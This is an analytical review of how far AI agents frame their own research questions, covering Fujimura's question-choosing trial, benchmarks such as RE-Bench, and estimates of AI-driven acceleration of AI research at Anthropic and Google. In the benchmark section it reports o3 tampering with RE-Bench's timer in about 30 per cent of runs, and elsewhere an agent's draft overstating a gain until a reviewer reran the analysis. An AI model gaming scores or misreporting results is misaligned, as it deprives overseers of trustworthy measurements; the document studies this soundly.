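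Complete logs would settle some of the disputes. OpenAI's first prompts would show whether anyone suggested a method to the agents, and Anthropic's full brief would show how much direction "high-level" covers. But logs don't show what a model learned in training or what people were thinking. Yin cites a timestamped transcript of the conversations with the AI, which is far better evidence than memory, but only Yin can say which hypotheses Yin had in mind before the AI replied.

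Nearly everyone who writes these accounts has an interest in how autonomous the AI appears. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they describe, King built the robot that he calls the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, and Yin grades the AI's contribution on a nine-level scale that Yin devised. The critics have interests too, since Buckmaster and Rodríguez Mestre are both defending their claims to have found the results first. These interests don't make the accounts false, but the same people often decide what to record, what to publish and what to call autonomous, and an outsider can check only what they release.

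## Trials in which the AI chooses its own question

In most discoveries credited to machines, people set the question, or at least a brief, before the search began. A few researchers have instead let the AI choose the question and recorded what it picked. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives the fullest record and separates three decisions: setting the research area, forming and choosing a specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. The AI Scientist generated its own specific ideas, but people set its area and picked the papers to submit. In Fujimura's trial, a person set the area in a sentence or two, the agent chose the question, and the results included every run.

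### A written procedure for finding a question

The agent was an ordinary coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It had a laptop, web access, 12 hours to produce a draft and about 7,300 words of instructions. These named no field or topic, but hinted at societal problems that someone could study with open data. A separate document told the agent how to find a question:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind, and score them no higher than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
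2. List at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024. Describe what each one makes possible without naming it, then look for people outside computer science who can now make a judgement that they couldn't make before. Write at least twelve questions this way.
3. Check every question for six known faults.
4. Look up earlier work on the best five, try out the best three briefly, and score all of them from 1 to 5 on seven scales.
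5. Send the best five, without their scores, to a different AI model for criticism.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The faults in step 3 include an unnecessary new technology, an answer that follows from the definitions, and a lack of public data to check the answer against.

This is a search among questions, much as Wiggins described it, with a person writing the higher-level rules. The checks determine which questions are allowed, the list of technologies directs the search, and the five scores define a good question. The agent applied the rules and gave the scores itself, and no software enforced the rules. It therefore had real framing autonomy over the question, within a procedure that Fujimura designed.

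### Thirteen development runs

Fujimura developed this procedure over 13 runs, revising the instructions along the way. The first run came closest to complete freedom, because the agent was given no field and no procedure for choosing a question. The agent, an earlier model, thought of two candidates and picked a well-worn topic, a variant of the birthday problem (how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday). It finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had.

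Later versions set an area, and the candidates followed the wording closely.

| What the instructions set | Model | What the agent proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5, then GPT-6 | AI or AI tools in 9 of 16 and 8 of 11 candidates |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5, twice | Language models or research practice in 16 of 19 and 15 of 18 |
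| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer systems in 11 of 15, and nothing on AI or research practice |
| No set field, with a hint about societal problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | Societal problems in 14 of 15 |

The most striking change is in the last row. The two previous runs used the same model and produced no societal candidates. Fujimura then added one sentence inviting research on societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates were about water, energy, health and similar subjects. That sentence may not explain the whole change, because the same version also dropped the restriction to computer science, named different readers and told the agent not to take topics from its own working conditions.

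An agent that proposes societal problems when asked for them is only following instructions, as a doctoral student probably would. The influences that nobody intended are more revealing. In the tenth run, the instructions limited the agent's storage and computing, and 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. Much as Simon found his question in a city budget he happened to be reading, the agent seems to have found some of its questions in its instructions, which were nearly all it had to read at the start. The model also made a difference. With instructions written in Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 used Japanese institutions and data in 14 of its 15 candidates in one run, while GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

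### Five runs, all reported

Fujimura then translated the instructions into English, froze them and reported five consecutive runs, each of which ended in a finished paper. The agent took between 33 and 72 minutes to choose a question and worked on the draft for 6.5 to 11.7 hours. The logs contain no research advice from people. Once a run had started, the agent received only standard messages to resume after an interruption, criticism it had requested from another model, and a review of its draft by a third model.

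Four of the five papers used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a year of satellite images of one spot.

| Question | Answer in the final paper |
|---|---|
| Can satellite embeddings pick out a year's change in US tree cover? | Correcting the embeddings did not reliably help, and a classifier trained directly on examples did better. |
| How much do forecasts for single places reveal about the chance that several will pass a temperature limit together? | They leave a wide range of possibilities, but figures for every pair of places would nearly settle it. |
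| Should surveyors return to the same places to measure change in the variety of Swiss crops? | Returning gave smaller errors than picking new places, but predicting no change at all was better still. |
| How should a mapmaker choose training points so that a map includes small wetlands? | One way of choosing them, combined with embeddings, found more small wetlands in the main test, but the gain did not carry over reliably to other projects. |
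| Do embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water conditions? | The agent could not establish a gain, because shuffled embeddings changed the results about as much as real ones. |

These questions are sensible, and the answers are modest. The agent's first draft on the last question reported a gain from embeddings without mentioning that shuffled embeddings did just as well. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, caught this by rerunning the analysis, and the agent changed its conclusion. The critic, GPT-6 Astra, never changed which question the agent picked, but in every run it changed what the study compared or measured.

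Across the five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage. All of the questions concerned society or the environment, but they drew on a narrow set of materials. In every run, the agent's list of technologies included AlphaEarth, a set of satellite embeddings from Google, and GenCast, a weather model. Four of the chosen studies used AlphaEarth. The first "obvious" question in every run was about heat.

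Fujimura points out that part of this narrowness comes from the procedure. A question had to use a recent technology whose results anyone could download, and there had to be public records to check the answer against, which few technologies have. The model's tendencies may explain the rest, but all five runs used the same model, so the trial can't separate their effect from the procedure's.

Two other AI models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, then reviewed each paper twice. Gemini's overall ratings averaged 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1. Gemini rated all the papers good enough for a workshop that accepts about 70 per cent of submissions, while Muse Wonder's verdicts were mostly undecided. Neither clearly recommended any of them for the main programme of a leading conference. The questions alone averaged 3.2 out of 5 from Gemini and 3.4 from Muse Wonder. In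 19 of the 20 reviews, the models judged that a reader could partly guess the main answer from how the agent had set up the study. This is a serious weakness because the procedure scores questions for unpredictability, and it suggests that the agent scored its own questions too generously.

Fujimura lists the trial's other weaknesses. It included no ablation, so nobody knows whether the procedure, the critic or the reviewer made any difference. Only AI models judged the papers. In the pre-registration, a plan published in advance, Fujimura promised five runs after a pilot. After three of them had finished and their results were known, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as one of the five and cancel the last run. This doesn't seem to have raised the ratings, since the pilot's paper scored lowest or joint lowest with both reviewers. Without it the averages would have been 5.5 and about 4.3.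 The cancelled run matters more, because if it had failed, Fujimura could not have written that every run produced a paper.

### A laboratory that turned down 75 questions

A physics experiment from the same month gave the AI a narrower area but a harder test, because the question had to work on real equipment. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes several AI agents that shared a laboratory for studying flaws in diamond. Each flaw behaves like a tiny magnet that microwaves can turn and a laser can read. Some agents proposed questions, and another, the "principal investigator", accepted or rejected them.

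The laboratory rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours because their answers were already known, their logic failed, their results would not matter or nobody could test them. The proposing agents could not see one another's work, but they kept returning to the same few ideas, which accounted for 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals. A manager agent noticed this and added these ideas to a list of forbidden ones. The next nine proposals went in seven new directions. But the question the laboratory finally pursued came from reworking a proposal it had already rejected.

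The AI asked how many calibration measurements are enough to predict how the flaws will respond to any sequence of up to L microwave pulses of a given kind. The proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements are enough, or 91 for three pulses. The principal investigator then proved that the minimum is L² + 1, or 10 for three pulses. It also set the rules for judging the experiment before any measurements were taken. The first run met all ten accuracy targets, but the agent rejected it because two control checks had failed. The signal had been drifting, and it jumped when someone switched on the room lights. A new run with a better procedure met every target and passed every check.

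The agents chose the question and the score, and the manager even changed the rules of the search for questions, which is an unusual amount of autonomy in framing a problem. The manager did this by extending an existing rule, since the instructions had excluded ideas from the group's earlier projects from the beginning. People had also built the apparatus and required a theoretical question in information science that depended essentially on physics and that this apparatus could test. Mansouri and colleagues describe one successful investigation in detail. The outcomes of the earlier projects would show whether it was typical.

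### What experts make of the questions

AI agents also judged the importance of the diamond question. The usual starting point for human opinions of machine-made ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). More than 100 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle text) wrote ideas of their own and reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible, and the AI's ideas also lacked variety. In a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, people carried the ideas out, and Fujimura's summary is that the AI's advantage disappeared. Many faults in a research idea show up only when someone tries it, so ratings of untested ideas are weak evidence of quality, whether the ideas come from people or AI.

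Those experiments used models that are now far out of date. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a newer system that wrote 665 research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One copy of GPT-5 or GPT-5.3 proposed a problem and another criticised it, and this repeated until the critic accepted the problem. The prompts defined a good problem as one that shows deep insight, connects different fields and is simple to state. Chen and Jiang chose 200 research directions in advance and asked for five problems in each, so about a third of the 1,000 requested problems never reached the final set.

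They report that "human verification" found many of the problems to be new to experts and worth studying, but they don't give the number of experts or any scores. They also concede that the problems are "not so exciting". One of the two they print concerns exotic spheres, which are spheres in the loose sense that allows stretching, but not in the stricter sense needed for calculus. The problem is whether an exotic sphere can be the "soul", or compact core, of a larger space that nowhere curves like a saddle. Part of this was settled in 1974, when Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer described an exotic sphere with suitable curvature. Extending that sphere along a straight line gives a space with the sphere as its soul. The rest of the problem, about spaces that twist around the sphere, is harder. The agent's critic approved this problem and they chose it as an example, even though it had been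 partly answered half a century ago, so the full list of 665 needs a lot of checking.

Nie, Wang and colleagues asked a similar question in a 2026 online report, *After42: Can AI propose interesting research questions?* According to Fujimura, they asked whether an agent's questions interest experts in mathematics, statistics, theoretical computer science and physics. An answer would be useful because experts in those fields can often tell quickly whether a problem is open.

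*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is the largest survey of expert opinion. Bao, Wu and colleagues took the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint's own. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate some of the models' hypotheses. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

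The scientists preferred ideas close to their own work. When deciding whether to pursue a hypothesis, they gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Senior scientists rated the AI's hypotheses no lower than others did but were less willing to pursue any of them. Expert ratings are therefore a biased measure of how good a question is, and an AI trained to score well with these raters would learn to propose safe questions.

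The models were biased against hypothesising that an expected effect is absent. Scientists seldom propose such hypotheses, and the authors did so in only 0.8 per cent of the papers, but every model did so even less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Journals publish few negative findings, and Bao and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to avoid them.

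They also tested AI judges, which bears on the ratings in Fujimura's trial. The judges scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts'. They also rated the AI's hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 for one judge and 6.67 to 4.36 for another). Fujimura's two reviewers are newer models and were less lenient, with Muse Wonder recommending rejection twice, but nobody has checked their scores against human ratings.

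People and machines also disagree about which questions matter. In *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six language models proposed major scientific questions for 2026, and panels of people and AI agents voted on them. In the final round on artificial intelligence, the question of how to build common standards for evaluating AI got seven votes from ten professors and none from 30 AI voters. The two groups agreed more about the main breakthroughs of 2025. On a measure that is 0 for identical voting patterns, they were 0.209 apart on past breakthroughs and 0.352 apart on future questions. But all the AI voters were GPT-5 playing different roles, so the 30 of them may amount to little more than one opinion. A second panel of professors might also have differed just as much from the first.

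### Whether the choice comes before the agent

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, think that most of this misses the decisive step, which is choosing the problem. In their view, that choice is made before anyone starts the agent, so no improvement to the software around the model can supply it. They limit their argument to the natural sciences, where testing an idea is slow and expensive, and accept that mathematics is different.

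Their example is the search for a solid material to carry charge inside a battery. A program called MatterGen can design materials with almost any property its users specify. It cannot decide whether the pressing need is for a material that conducts well, one that stays stable where it touches other parts, or one that a factory can make cheaply, so someone still has to make that choice.

Bisht and colleagues add that AI makes people's choices of question worse. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who relied on statistics in the Vietnam War. People who commit it measure what is easy to measure and treat the rest as unimportant. Machine learning needs plenty of data and a numerical score, so researchers who want to use it tend to choose problems that have both, instead of starting with a need.

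The trials of October 2026 counter part of this argument, which Bisht and colleagues made in May. The agents in the diamond laboratory rejected questions as insignificant or already answered, and both they and Fujimura's agent settled on a specific question after they had started. People had chosen the area, the equipment and the standards beforehand. However, Fujimura's trial could illustrate the McNamara fallacy. The instructions told the agent to begin with new technologies and to keep only questions with public data behind them, and it ended up with satellite embeddings four times out of five. A person wrote those instructions, with good reason, because the agent had to be able to check its answers.

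### Twelve models with similar ideas

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. This tends to make its output less varied, so Bisht and colleagues also expected different companies' models to produce much the same scientific ideas.

The researchers tested 12 models from four providers on 50 papers about materials and 52 about biology. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the models should agree. In the other, the model read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend the work, where variety is desirable. Each model answered ten times per paper. The researchers converted each answer into a vector, or list of numbers, and calculated how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that they point in exactly the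 same direction.

On the open-ended task, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72 for the materials papers and 0.76 for biology. For answers from different providers, the averages were 0.64 and 0.69. A second measure estimates how many distinct ideas a set of answers contains. For the materials papers, ten answers from a single model contained an estimated 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten answers from ten different models contained only 3.6. For biology, the estimates were 2.6 and 3.1.

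This is good evidence that asking a second company's model adds little beyond what asking the first one again would. No people took part, so it doesn't show that the models vary less than people would. Every answer also had to extend the same paper, and ten scientists given that task would also share much of their vocabulary.

Bao and colleagues did compare models with people. Ordinary chat models gave hypotheses that clustered together, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, varied about as much as the human authors. The two results are compatible, since models can resemble one another while people resemble one another just as much. But each puzzle had only one team of authors, so the survey can't show how much several teams would have differed over the same puzzle. The models were also given puzzles that the human authors had to find for themselves.

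### Whether people crowd together too

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares AI-generated research ideas with human papers, and the comparison appears at first to favour people. Tang and Yang used five kinds of agent and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas, starting each time from five related papers. On average, the ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out than human papers in the same research area. They also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas contained a research question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent contained a new method.

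The people in this comparison had a different task from the models. Ideas made by blending five papers will usually fall somewhere between them, so a collection of such ideas will be less spread out than the papers themselves. A human paper may cite one of the five in passing and be about something else entirely, which makes it look adventurous. Most human papers in an established field probably also keep the old question and change the method, so the 10.5 per cent should be compared with a human figure. Four of the five language models were small, but the ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, were the least spread out of all.

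The range of research topics narrows when scientists use AI, even though people choose the topics. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics. Scientists may have picked those topics because AI works best where data are plentiful. Bao and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the narrowing they saw in medical papers after 2022. Even if the models' suggestions are as varied as people's own, scientists will narrow the range if they keep choosing the probable and familiar ones.

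Bisht and colleagues anticipate the objection that human scientists also follow the crowd. They reply that the fair comparison is with science as a whole, in which people check, criticise and repeat one another's work. Models with the same leanings are unlikely to correct each other in this way. This is a good reason not to replace a community of scientists with a dozen language models, but it has little to do with whether any one of those models chose its question autonomously.

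Agreement between models on which question to study is poor evidence about autonomy in general. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived separately at natural selection after both had read Thomas Malthus on population, and no one takes this as evidence that they didn't think for themselves. A program that picked its topics at random would rarely agree with other programs, but it would not be choosing questions in any useful sense. Models may agree because one question is plainly the best available, because they learned from the same literature, or because they had the same instructions. Only shared instructions involve someone directing the particular search.

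A better test of who made a choice is to change what people supplied and see whether the choice changes too. Fujimura's development runs did this informally, and they suggest that the wording of the instructions largely determined the area. Within that area, the agent chose forests, weather, crops and wetlands in different runs with the same wording, so it still had a good deal to decide.

### A fair comparison with people

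Even the effect of the instructions' wording is hard to judge without comparing the agent with people given the same instructions. An experimenter could give Fujimura's instructions to a few dozen researchers, each working alone with the same data, web access and roughly one-hour limit for choosing a question. Without help from AI, they would write 15 candidates, apply the six checks and pick one. The experimenter would run the agent the same number of times, using several models.

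We could then compare the variety among the researchers with the variety among the models, and one researcher's repeated attempts with repeated runs of one model. Half of each group would receive the instructions without the sentence about societal problems. If the researchers' candidates shifted as much as the agent's did, the shift would be an effect of the instructions and not of anything specific to machines. If an ecologist kept proposing wetlands with or without the sentence, people would have interests that persist when the instructions change, which the agent lacked.

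The result would depend on which researchers took part. Thirty people from one department have had much the same training and might agree as closely as the models do, while thirty from different fields and countries would probably choose more varied questions. It would be worth recruiting both groups, because comparing the models with a single department would show whether they are unusually uniform, and comparing them with a mixed group would show what science would lose by relying on models.

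Raters should not know who wrote which question, and someone should carry out a random sample of the studies, because the AI's advantage in 2024 disappeared once studies were carried out. Fujimura plans to have people evaluate the five papers, which would provide the missing human judges but still leave the agent without human competitors.

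## What capability evaluations of research agents measure

The people who test research agents for AI companies usually give the agents questions to work on, whereas Fujimura's agent picked its own. The testers want to know whether a model could take over much of the work of building its successors, because AI might then improve faster than anyone can learn to control it. Several companies' safety policies include thresholds for this ability.

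*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions of the threshold Anthropic has used since July 2026. The company must observe or expect its models improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automation by AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to extra computing power, for example. Neither condition depends on who chooses the research questions. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold even if people framed every experiment, provided that machines carried out the experiments fast enough.

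### Three early benchmarks

In October 2024, Chan and colleagues at OpenAI released MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent wins a medal if its entry would have earned one in the original contest. A month later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published RE-Bench. For this benchmark, Wijk and colleagues wrote seven machine-learning engineering tasks and gave them to AI agents and 61 human experts.

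PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An agent has to write code that reproduces each paper's results without seeing the original code. A language model marks each attempt against a long list of requirements that the papers' authors helped to write.

| Choice | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People | People |
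| Representation | Agent, usually starting from people's code | Agent | Mostly people, because the paper describes the method |
| Moves | Agent, within each task's rules | Agent | Agent |
| Score | People | People | People |
| Data | Mostly people | People | People, through the paper |
| Reported outputs | People, who take the best of several attempts | Agent submits one entry and people average the runs | Agent submits one set of code and people average the runs |

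One RE-Bench task shows what this leaves for the agent to do. The agent receives a working script that fine-tunes a small language model, which means training an existing model a little further. It has to make the script run faster without changing the model that comes out. People supplied the script, the model, the training examples, the computer and a program that times the result. METR also wrote a good solution of its own, the reference, and set the scale so that the original script scores 0 and the reference scores 1:

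score = log(original time ÷ new time) ÷ log(original time ÷ reference time)

Suppose the original script takes 240 seconds and the reference takes 60. An agent that cuts the time to 120 seconds has halved it once, while the reference halved it twice, so the agent scores 0.5. To get there, it might measure which steps are slow, find that the chips sit idle while data loads, rewrite that part and time the script again. The agent has a lot of freedom over the moves and some over the representation, but it doesn't have to decide whether to fine-tune this model at all.

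With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. Both groups worked within the same frame, so the difference in scores reflects execution.

Some later models did well by exploiting loopholes in the scoring. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had done this in about 30 per cent of its RE-Bench runs, including every run of the fine-tuning task. An agent that tampers with the timer changes its own score, much as one of EURISKO's heuristics did. But it has not found a better way to measure a script's speed, so the tampering does not show framing autonomy.

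On MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9 per cent of the competitions with one attempt at each and 34.1 per cent with eight. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9 per cent in every competition, it would have won a medal in 77 per cent of them with eight independent attempts. The model must therefore have had a good chance in some competitions and almost none in others. By early 2026 the best agents on the public leaderboard were winning medals in more than 60 per cent of the competitions.

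PaperBench was harder at first. In the original tests, the best agent met 21 per cent of the requirements, weighted by importance. People with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41 per cent on three of the papers after 48 hours.

### What replaced them

Tests like these stop being useful when most models do well on them. In early 2026, LessWrong contributor wunan noted that Anthropic had described all its own tests of AI research ability as close to that point.

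One replacement measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes, and that the length has since doubled roughly every four months. METR's main version of this measure uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it overstates what a model can do reliably. It also measures execution rather than the ability to decide what to pursue. A task that would take a person a month can still come with an exact goal and a program that checks the answer, while deciding to abandon a line of research might take an afternoon.

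Another approach combines many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can replace easier ones without restarting the scale. The best-known such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Neither approach has solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

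### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on automation now comes from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished data about Anthropic's models and research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees.

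METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends a good deal on what goes into the index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An outsider who sees only a company's released models will therefore tend to underestimate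 its pace.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but the 80 per cent is a judgement that readers cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

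The phrase "well-specified tasks" means that the improving models are good at working on problems already defined for them. The research that improved them was still led largely by people, according to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, which reports that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers. It adds that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people were still doing much of the work of defining the problems.

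### What it means for Claude to lead a task

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the figure as one of several that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies.

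According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise. None of the measured work reached AL5, but more than 90 per cent involved at least collaboration between Claude and people.

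To get the figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels. Claude was therefore investigating and rating work it had helped do. Anthropic's staff could check the ratings by rating a random sample themselves without seeing Claude's.

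The share of tasks that an AI leads also depends on how finely someone divides the work. If Claude leads three tasks out of ten, its share is 30 per cent. If the researchers split each of those three into three smaller tasks, Claude leads nine out of 16, or 56 per cent, although the work is the same. Deciding what to research next might count as only one task and still determine most of what a company achieves.

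By definition, a person writes the high-level prompt at AL4, so the 26 per cent mostly measures execution autonomy. The prompt determines how much framing Claude does. "Make this script faster" leaves Claude much less to decide than "find out why the last model got worse at chemistry".

Anthropic has tested one part of framing more directly. According to The Next Web, it took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's proposed next step with the one a human researcher had taken. Claude did as well or better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This test comes closer to measuring research judgement than any of the three benchmarks, but the result depends on which points Anthropic picked. If the researcher had gone wrong at many of them, the human choices would be easy to beat. Each session also had a goal that somebody had already set.

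### Google's measure of human involvement

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about the company's own AI research. It finds that AI has not significantly accelerated that research from end to end, and that some components are becoming automated but people remain involved. The news site Decrypt, covering the report in October, wrote that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

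Subtracting Google's 88 per cent from 100 gives 12 per cent, but this isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26 per cent because the two companies counted different things. Google's figure covers changes to code, while Anthropic's covers research tasks, including some that need little code. They also seem to distinguish human-led from AI-led work differently. If an engineer asks an agent for a new feature, reads the result and sends it back once with a correction, Google might count the change as steered by a human, and Anthropic might count the task as led by Claude.

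In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that the laboratory's agents now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. This gives the agents framing autonomy over the data and perhaps the question. The extent of that autonomy depends on the size of the budget and the range of permitted experiments, neither of which the laboratory has disclosed.

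### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Companies have found it hard to apply their own thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

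By August the question was whether the acceleration had reached a factor of two. Anthropic said in a public document that it had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

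On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. A forecast is probably a better basis for the decision than waiting for a clear measurement, because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and no available method can distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2.03.

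### Two ways to misread a high score

A high score on framed tasks doesn't show that a model could run a research programme. Running one means deciding which problems to spend next year's computing budget on, noticing when a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful, and stopping a project that still produces small gains. RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench require none of these decisions.

The score still matters even though people framed the task, because an AI company employs hundreds of people who can frame tasks. If each of them has more good ideas than time to test them, an AI that only carries out the tests could speed up the whole company.

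People disagree about how much faster the researchers must become to double overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment at Anthropic, uses a model in which a company improves its AI by using more training compute and by finding better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two are equally important, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

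Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required productivity gain nearer fivefold. Anthropic had once estimated that it would need to be about ten times the gain it was seeing, or around fortyfold if the title's fourfold figure were correct.

Cotra notes that ten is close to the gain of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. Such reports deserve some suspicion. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The programmers used much weaker models than today's, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

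These estimates also bear on framing. Let f be the share of a researcher's time that originally went on framing, and suppose AI makes everything else s times faster but doesn't help with framing at all. The researcher's overall speed-up is then:

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

If framing took half of the time and AI doesn't speed it up, the overall speed-up can't exceed 2. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about code, where AI doesn't speed up the work programmers do besides coding. If framing took a fifth of the time and the rest becomes 20 times faster, the overall speed-up is about 4.2. For the speed-up to reach 10, framing must have taken less than a tenth of the time. So if Anthropic's researchers really are ten times as productive, either framing was a small part of their work or AI is already helping with it.

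The formula assumes that researchers go on framing as carefully as before, but they may not need to. A researcher with fast, cheap agents can test 20 ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. OpenAI did something like this when it gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems. In AI research, this approach works for small experiments but not for the largest training runs, which cost too much to repeat 20 times.

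Many decisions require knowing only the speed of progress. A company deciding how soon to strengthen its security, or a government estimating how long it has to prepare for the next generation of models, doesn't need to know who chose the questions. Anthropic's threshold is used for this kind of decision.

An AI's ability to frame problems on its own matters more when people might not be there to do it. Thieves who stole a model but had no expert researchers would depend on this ability, as would a company that wanted to let agents run a research group overnight or for a month. A government limit on how many researchers a laboratory could employ would slow the laboratory only while it needed those researchers.

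If agents are much better at solving problems that people have defined than at defining problems themselves, they will probably help more with improving models than with judging whether models are safe. Mathematical ability can be measured with a clear score, but honesty can't, so much of the work of finding out whether a model is honest is deciding what to measure.

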